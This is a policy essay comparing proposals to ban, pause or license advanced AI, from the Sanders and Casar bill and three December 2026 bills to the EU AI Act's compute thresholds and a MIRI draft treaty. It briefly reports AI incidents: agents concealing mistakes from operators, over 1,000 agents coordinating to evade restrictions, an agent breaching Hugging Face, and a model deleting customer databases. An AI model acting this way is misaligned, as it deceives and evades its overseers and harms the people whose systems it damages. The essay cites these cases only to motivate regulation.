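Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. How much this should worry a government depends on how likely such measures are to be needed. Suppose a needless ban does 1 unit of harm and the lack of a necessary one does 99. If *p* is the chance that the ban is necessary, and the ban works, it is the better choice when 99*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1%. Narayanan and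 Kapoor give no probabilities and describe their scenario as the median outcome. The median outcome can be harmless even when the chance of disaster is 40%, so safety advocates could accept the whole forecast and still want the ban. But they can't accept resilience as the answer to the worst case, extinction, because no one would be left to recover.

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the superintelligence story more bluntly but wants intervention. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he writes that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence and are many key innovations away from it. He also writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, which makes it hard to see how he can know that many innovations are missing. The essay appeared on September 10, ten weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.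 That proof doesn't refute him, since mathematics is only one field, but it makes his confidence harder to share.

Newport's argument for intervention doesn't depend on the forecast. He thinks people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do along the way. He cites the breach at Hugging Face, where in his account OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, removed restrictions and ran it in a poorly isolated environment to do well on a hacking test. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction. He wants someone to step in because he considers the companies incapable of reforming themselves, though the essay doesn't specify how.

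Newport points out that systems for playing games, predicting protein structures and driving cars owe little to language models, so slowing two companies would not stop AI research. But he doesn't ask developers to build only such systems. He would let the companies keep selling products based on language models if they stopped pursuing superintelligence and followed ordinary safety protocols. OpenAI has isolated its models more strictly since the breach. If recklessness caused the breakouts, as Newport argues, they should now become rare.

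## Proposals to prohibit or license advanced AI

Newport wants someone to intervene but doesn't specify how. Members of Congress have since proposed a ban, a pause and several kinds of license.

A ban prohibits anyone from building a kind of AI system until lawmakers repeal it or, as in the Statement on Superintelligence, until the world meets a stated condition. A pause stops work that might be acceptable later, so its effect depends heavily on the event that ends it. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a moratorium on new data centers that would end when Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The moratorium could continue indefinitely if Congress never passed such a law.

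Under a licensing law, a company must apply to a regulator, which examines each model and approves or rejects it before release. The requirement has no end date. Under a weaker rule, a company may release a model unless the regulator objects. If the regulator can review only ten models a year and companies produce thirty, the licensing law makes twenty models wait, while the weaker rule lets companies release those twenty without a review.

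### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. The bill provides for a ban, a pause and licensing.

The permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, had also included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which would have prohibited AGI as well.

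The bill also addresses "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. The difference matters because a strict ban on deception might prohibit models now on sale, as OpenAI's agents have already concealed mistakes from their operators. A strict ban on help with weapons might also prohibit some biological design tools, which are narrow systems.

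The pause would begin immediately and apply to work on advanced AI, which the bill defines by training compute. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This endpoint is more definite than the data center bill's, but a Congress that favored the pause could prolong it by refusing to fund the staff.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to work on advanced AI or sell it. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model publicly. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies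 would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the state dissolves the company.

Much AI work would stay legal under the bill. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Most narrow systems fall far below the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Te Hiku Media trained its recognizer on eight chips, and even if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without stopping, they would need about 40 years to reach the threshold. The pause applies to development, so companies could apparently keep selling their existing general-purpose models until the charter requirement took effect, unless a model already counted as superintelligence.

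The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its safeguards, along with similar commitments from Meta and Anthropic, and charges that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor them. That goes a bit too far, since OpenAI did delay Astra for more safety testing. But OpenAI set the length of that delay itself, and the sponsors want to end that arrangement.

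### Its critics and its prospects

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that favors faster innovation, called the ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the most dire risks remain speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems. He also expects China to keep developing advanced AI if the United States stops. The risk of extinction can fairly be called speculative, but the sponsors also cite actual incidents, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around their restrictions and the company took almost two weeks to notice.

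Some supporters of strict rules also hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Several AI company employees, however, endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

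The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and ABC News considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) said that even if the bill failed, it showed Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress then, but President Trump could veto the bill. The day before it was unveiled, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The sponsors may be looking beyond his presidency. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates.

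### Three bills that would oversee AI instead of banning it

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three other serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

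| Proposal | Rule for a new model | Who examines it | What sets the proposal apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | No advanced development during the pause, then a charter and approval | The new Department of AI | Permanent ban on superintelligence |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organizations | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Possible limits on how fast abilities grow |
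| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | The least prescriptive of the four |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would keep a model off the market until someone approves it, which gives the regulator the stronger position. But the approval is only reliable if the examination is rigorous, and if companies could choose and pay their own verifiers, strict verifiers would lose customers to lenient ones.

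The draft SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by having government employees test models both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them. The earlier test matters because many of the 2026 incidents happened before there was a product. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

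The same draft is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the pace of progress toward more capable AI. A center in the Commerce Department could limit growth in the abilities of companies' models or in the resources that go into them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The center could use these powers to slow a company down a great deal, but the company could still aim for AGI.

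Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, except for emergency powers to halt a model. AI can change considerably in that time. For example, OpenAI had not released GPT-5 18 months before the draft appeared. The draft is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

Representative Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act together in July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes that version, which would have licensed outside verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend models in an emergency, including models a company used only internally. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

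The July version set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the largest fine for one violation would have been roughly half a percent of its daily revenue. A fine that size might persuade a company to file its reports on time but would hardly persuade it to hold back a profitable model, so the power to suspend matters more.

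### Approval without a licensing law

In practice, American companies may already need the government's permission to release their most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes these events.

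Others had similar doubts. At the end of July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that nobody yet knew the exact review process, what counted as a frontier model, or whether the framework was truly voluntary. A news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu mentions White House "clampdowns" on both companies' models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

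Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this approach. Formalizing it could make a considerable difference even if the same officials did the reviewing, because a company that fails a published test knows what to fix and can ask a court whether the regulator applied the test correctly. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased an official.

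Rather than wait for Congress, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

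If the plaintiffs won, a judge would decide what the companies may build and when they could resume work. The warnings are useful evidence, because a company can't easily call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has publicly described it. But the legal obstacles are large. California generally lets private plaintiffs bring such claims only if they have lost money or property, and a possible future catastrophe doesn't easily meet that requirement. A judge might also think a decision this large belongs to a legislature.

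In September, Public Citizen had asked for measures short of a ban in a letter to Senate leaders, which it signed with the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and other groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The groups wanted binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and no override of state laws.

### A draft treaty

A national ban can't stop a company in another country, so the Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But it leaves the terms of those agreements to negotiators.

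*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a proposal by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticized it in 2012. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips that make large training runs possible. People would keep access to current, safe applications.

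The draft also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, for example by helping a laboratory train a model without inspectors noticing. The prohibition is needed because a limit on computation weakens as methods improve. If someone finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, developers can stay within a fixed limit and still train a model that would previously have required ten times that limit.

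This part of the treaty could hurt builders of narrow systems. Te Hiku Media would be free to train its speech recognizer, but a university researcher could be prohibited from publishing a more efficient training method intended for small languages, because the method might help general-purpose models equally. None of the American bills, at least as their sponsors describe them, would restrict ordinary research as much.

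Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to last until AI development can proceed without risking extinction, misuse or conflict between states. That condition is even harder to meet than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, because a reliable way to control an AI would not by itself prevent states from fighting over it. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it right away, though progress in AI could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist, and it still seems to be missing a year later, judging by Trump's remark at the United Nations about a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

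### What the public wants

Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but few polls measure support for these laws. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, found that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their own publication, Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

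These results give politicians a reason to propose legislation. They are weaker evidence that the public wants a ban, because someone who answers "too fast" may be thinking of their job or their child's homework, and might be satisfied with the FRONTIER Act. It is also easy to answer "somewhat concerned" when asked about human survival. A poll that described the pause, the 20-year prison terms, and the medical research they might delay would be more useful to Sanders and Casar, though it might also find less support.

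### The main objections

Castro's complaint about lost medical and scientific benefits is a strong objection to a pause. General-purpose models have a clear advantage in mathematics and large programming jobs, and stronger ones would probably extend it to other fields. Supporters can reply that scientists would keep their existing models during a pause on development, including the ones that recently proved major theorems, as well as specialist tools for proteins and weather. The loss is therefore the difference between today's models and the ones companies would have built during the pause. That difference is small over six months but could be very large over ten years, which is a good reason to write a firm end date into the law.

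Licensing can also protect the largest companies. If meeting the rules cost $10 million a year, that would be a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's at its recent rate. Lawmakers can exempt small firms. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a draft called the Great American AI Act covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. However, that threshold would also exempt a new laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a very powerful model before selling anything. A threshold based on training spending would cover such a laboratory.

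Large companies can also shape the rules directly. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that it might even make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A permanent ban is less open to this objection because it would also stop the leading companies from building the prohibited systems, but under a pause the companies with the best models could keep selling them while nobody was allowed to catch up.

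McCarthy's worry about a self-appointed priesthood applies to all of these proposals. Officials who read every company's development plans could favor their friends, or demand abilities for the government that they deny to everyone else. Supporters can answer that the US government already holds back models without published criteria, so a statute with clear standards and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. This is a good argument for a license but a weaker one for the ban. The ban's penalties are severe and its central term is hard to define, so a cautious researcher might avoid lawful work for fear of prison.

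AI-ethics critics object that laws about the most powerful models overlook the harm that ordinary ones do. The four American proposals would do little for a data worker in Nairobi or a patient whose transcript contains an invented illness. Supporters reply that one law need not do everything. The September letter called its demands a minimum and mentioned stronger safety rules for children's chatbots as a further step, and the three December proposals would leave states free to act. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might also help some people who are already suffering losses, such as the customers whose databases GPT-5.6 deleted. But Congress has limited time for AI, and if it passed a law on superintelligence first, data workers could wait years for a law that helps them.

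## Where the law could draw the line between narrow and general AI

Any law that bans, pauses or licenses advanced AI has to define which systems it covers. If the definition covers too few, companies can keep building what lawmakers meant to stop, and if it covers too many, the makers of a weather model may need a license meant for chatbots. Lawmakers can base the definition on training compute, the range of tasks a system can do, its measured capability, or its autonomy and use.

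Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start, which makes it convenient for regulators. But a large weather model may take more compute than a small chat model, so a compute threshold can cover the narrow system but not the general one. Developers can also stay under a threshold by finding more efficient methods.

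The range of tasks a system can perform is closest to what people mean by "general", but someone has to decide what counts as one task. Transcribing speech in 99 languages could be one task or 99. A developer could also describe a broad model as a product for a single job.

A model's measured capability depends heavily on how testers run it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software around the model) and 62.7% with another, so a legal limit of 80% would have covered it only with the first. A developer who wanted a low score could probably get one. A limit based on ability alone would also cover narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

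A system's autonomy and use can both change after the sale. A customer can connect a question-answering model to software that lets it act, or ask an AI office assistant for medical advice. A company can also claim that people are in charge because an employee presses an approval button, whether or not they read what is on the screen. A rule that restricted systems based on autonomy alone would also cover self-driving cars.

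### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act is the best working example because it combines several of these tests and is already partly in force. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. Because the definition depends on what the model can do, a company can't avoid it by selling a chat model as a customer-service assistant.

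The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible. Instead, they treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about 10²³ operations. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

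The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models it had looked at, which noncommercial groups had built for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it can do an unusually wide range of them. The guidelines give eight examples of narrow models trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. These models transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, play chess or video games, model weather or other physical systems, generate music, and make sound effects.

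Only the game-playing and weather models fail the criterion, because they don't produce the listed kinds of output. The other six meet it and count as narrow only because of the exception. The examples show that the criterion can't separate narrow models from general ones without a person looking at what the model does. They aren't evidence of how often the criterion misclassifies models, because the Commission chose them to explain the exception.

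In the EU, a mistake of this kind has fairly mild consequences. The maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the same criterion triggered a ban, the maker of a large speech recognizer would have to get an exemption before starting work.

### How Whisper would be classed

Gebru's main example of an overly general model, OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, would almost certainly count as narrow. If its training took more than 10²³ operations, it would meet the criterion because it generates text, but it closely resembles the large transcriber that the Commission gives as an example of a narrow model. Whisper also translates speech, but transcription and translation are closely related and hardly amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks". If its training took less compute, the case for calling it narrow would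 be stronger. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The rules for general-purpose models would therefore not cover Whisper's invented sentences. A hospital's use of Whisper might come under another part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and it will not take full effect until 2028.

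Regulating by use makes sense for Whisper, because a sentence it invents can do more harm in a patient's record than in a podcast transcript. It works less well for a chat model, since a doctor can paste a patient's notes into a service sold for office work and the seller may never find out.

### The higher tier and its enforcement

The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to safeguards it has added. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

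Compute therefore serves as a first filter, and the final classification can depend on capability. But the Commission judges capability against the most advanced models of the time, not a fixed standard. As those models improve, an older model could drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the 10²⁵ threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

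The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, enough to affect a decision to release a model.

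So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) reports this in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and summarizes an open letter from three civil society groups, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The groups also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims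 about compute.

### Stricter limits in other proposals

The proposals to stop AGI or superintelligence use the same unit but very different numbers. Aguirre sets out his limits in the appendices to his 2025 essay, beginning with *Compute accounting technical details*. The treaty figures come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the same two main training thresholds as the draft treaty.

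| Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| 10²³ | EU: a model with the listed outputs is probably general-purpose. Draft treaty: ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on training |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of systemic risk. Sanders and Casar bill: pause on development, then a charter. Aguirre: registration |
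| 10²⁷ | Aguirre: ban on training |

Aguirre's ban starts at a thousand times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues set the treaty's limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. Two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), already exceeded it in 2025. Aguirre can allow larger models because he would also regulate those below his cap.

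The treaty's lower threshold could affect very small developers. If the eight chips that Te Hiku Media used for its Māori speech recognizer each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without stopping, they would reach the threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks. The station's government would have to report the training in advance, hand over the code, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The inspectors would hear recordings that the station guards on behalf of Māori speakers. The draft requires protection against copying, but Te Hiku might reasonably object to any outside access.

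Two of the proposals also define superintelligence by what it could do. The draft treaty covers an AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar clause and a broader one that, in Stan's paraphrase, covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks.

The word "most" makes the result depend on how officials divide up human abilities. Suppose a model beats people at mathematics, programming and translation but not at teaching or running an office. It wins in three of five fields, which is most of them, but in only two of four if officials treat mathematics and programming as one field. Officials would also have to decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert.

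Testing whether a system could destroy humanity is harder still, because nobody can safely run a direct test. The draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. This makes the rule enforceable, but a company could break it by developing a weather model above the limits without authorization.

### Four systems under each test

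The table applies the main tests to four systems. It assumes that the three specialized systems each took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, twice the figure in the Commission's examples, and that the chat model took 5 × 10²⁵.

| Test | Speech transcriber | Protein-structure model | Game-playing program | Chat model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: draft treaty, 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption | Banned without an exemption | Banned without an exemption | Banned without an exemption |
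| Compute: Sanders and Casar bill, 10²⁵ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Paused |
| Compute: Aguirre's cap, 10²⁷ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Range of tasks: EU | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |
| Range of tasks: Aguirre | Narrow | Narrow | General if it resembles MuZero | General |
| Capability: Aguirre's expert level | Strong if it matches expert transcribers | Strong | Strong | Strong if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks |
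| Capability: the bill's superintelligence clause | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on which tasks count |
| Autonomy: Aguirre | Weak | Weak | Weak if it acts only in games | Strong if it can carry out long tasks without oversight |

The treaty's limit applies to all four, so the narrow systems would need exemptions. A governing council could grant these by a two-thirds vote, and the draft mentions medical technology and self-driving vehicles as candidates. A protein model might qualify as medical technology. The transcriber would need the council to accept a new category, which could take a long time if other governments suspected it was a disguised language model.

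MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, shows that two reasonable definitions of generality can classify the same system differently. It learned chess, Go and dozens of video games without being told the rules. Aguirre counts it as strongly general, a label that partly depends on the ability to learn new tasks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that can only play chess or video games as narrow. DeepMind used one general method to train a separate, narrow network for each game, so a law would have to specify whether it regulates the method or the trained networks.

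Aguirre's classification would regulate MuZero, a program that plays Go, more strictly than GPT-4, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Few people would think MuZero needs closer supervision. His rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He lists MuZero as strong in generality and intelligence but GPT-4 as strong only in generality. MuZero's developer would therefore have to register its training and get a safety case and independent audits approved. GPT-4's developer would need a safety case only for some uses, and would have to register only if the training exceeded Aguirre's separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

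His test for autonomy is better designed. It covers a system that can act for many steps without much oversight and one that someone can easily modify to do so, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by selling a model without tools and leaving customers to add them. Regulators would still have to decide what "easily" means, and the answer would change as outside developers publish better software for turning models into agents.

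### How fast a compute limit erodes

A fixed compute limit weakens as fast as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will drop below the 10²⁵ threshold in about 15 months and below the treaty's 10²⁴ in a little over two and a half years.

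Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of these models, since they used less than a tenth of the computation it permits. They would also have been below the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

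Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. An official relying on those estimates could have treated a model as covered when it wasn't. This supports the open letter's request for a way to verify what companies declare.

Regulators could lower a threshold every year as training becomes more efficient. To keep the 10²⁵ threshold at the same level of ability, they would have to reduce it to about 4.6 × 10²² after three years. But the Commission's examples of narrow systems already use 10²⁴, about twenty times that. Their developers would become more efficient too, though perhaps not at the same rate, and a weather agency may prefer to use the gain for better forecasts. A law with a lower threshold therefore has to rely more on its exceptions for narrow systems.

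France and Germany want to raise the EU's threshold instead, which also makes sense if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models. As companies spend more on training, the threshold has to rise to keep that group small. If the aim is to prevent a particular danger, it has to fall as methods improve. Legislators have to choose between these aims before they can judge whether 10²⁵ is out of date.

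The sixfold annual rate is estimated from past models and could slow. The treaty is meant to slow it by restricting research. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better methods come partly from running many experiments, so limiting a company's total computing might slow progress more than limiting any one training run. The EU's count leaves out most of the computing used for these experiments, because it excludes exploratory research whose only benefit is what the researchers learn.

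### Changing, copying and combining models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach this level.

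The rule protects small companies that adapt a model for one language or one hospital, but it is a poor measure of changes in a model's ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a model could recover medical skill its developers had suppressed by training on text equal to about 0.01% of the original training data. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the recovery took about 0.01% of the original compute, less than 1/3,000 of the EU's limit. Their models were small, and the figure for a large one may differ.

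Aguirre would add fine-tuning to the original total. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ for each round of further training. Read literally, that would allow a developer to run ten consecutive rounds of 9 × 10²². Each round is above the reporting threshold, so inspectors would see it, but they would need the authority to add the rounds together.

The EU's guidelines and Aguirre's method differ more sharply on distillation. Suppose a developer uses a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴. The EU's guidelines don't count the larger model's training, so the smaller one stays below the 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk. Aguirre counts both, for a total of about 1.05 × 10²⁶, and would require registration. His method is better for estimating ability, because the small model inherits some of what the large one learned. It is also harder to apply,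 because a developer who distills a competitor's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

A developer could also build a broad system from separate narrow models. Fifty specialist models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, would use 5 × 10²⁵ training operations in total. The EU's guidelines call for adding these figures together when a developer merges the models' parameters into one model, but that provision doesn't obviously apply to fifty models that only exchange messages. In his essay, Aguirre accepts such combinations if people keep control of the whole system. It would be sensible to apply an autonomy test at that level.

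Limits on training also don't cover computation during use. A model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, and many copies can work on one job. Aguirre would cap running systems at 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips can do at full speed. He would count all the computation that could have affected an answer, so a company couldn't avoid the cap by dividing the work among copies that share their results. But he also suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. A translation service with enough users could exceed the cap by that measure, even if each translation took very little computing.

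### Exemptions for narrow systems

Regulators can fill some of these gaps by using compute to decide whose models to examine, then considering tasks, ability and autonomy before prohibiting anything. They also need a quick way to approve harmless systems. Aguirre proposes one in his strict liability rules, which would exempt a developer whose system was narrow, meaning it had "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which the developer designed and trained it. The developer could claim the exemption with a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

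This definition is close to that of a well-scoped system, and it would give developers a financial reason to state a task in advance. A law could also withdraw the exemption if a company started selling the system for other tasks.

A safety case would be expensive for a small developer, so Aguirre offers a simpler exemption for anyone below a compute threshold, who would only have to supply credible estimates. He wants this threshold to be no more than a tenth of his caps. At the highest value he allows, 10²⁶ operations for training, most Claude models released in 2026 would qualify on training compute, and only the matching limit on computation during use, 10¹⁹ operations a second, might exclude them. A training threshold of 10²⁴ would exempt far fewer powerful models and still spare Te Hiku, whose eight chips would need about four years to reach it.

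## Competition and the problem of stopping alone

A legislature can bind only the developers in its jurisdiction, however well it defines AGI. Opponents of stopping therefore argue that whoever gives up AGI leaves it to a less careful rival. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". O'Sullivan pointed out that companies profit from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong.

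### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between racing to AGI and stopping at narrow systems and tools. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 5. A country that builds AGI first and controls it gets 10, and the other gets 0 because the winner has power over it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average, but loses 1 by hurrying, leaving 4. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

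| If the winner keeps control | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

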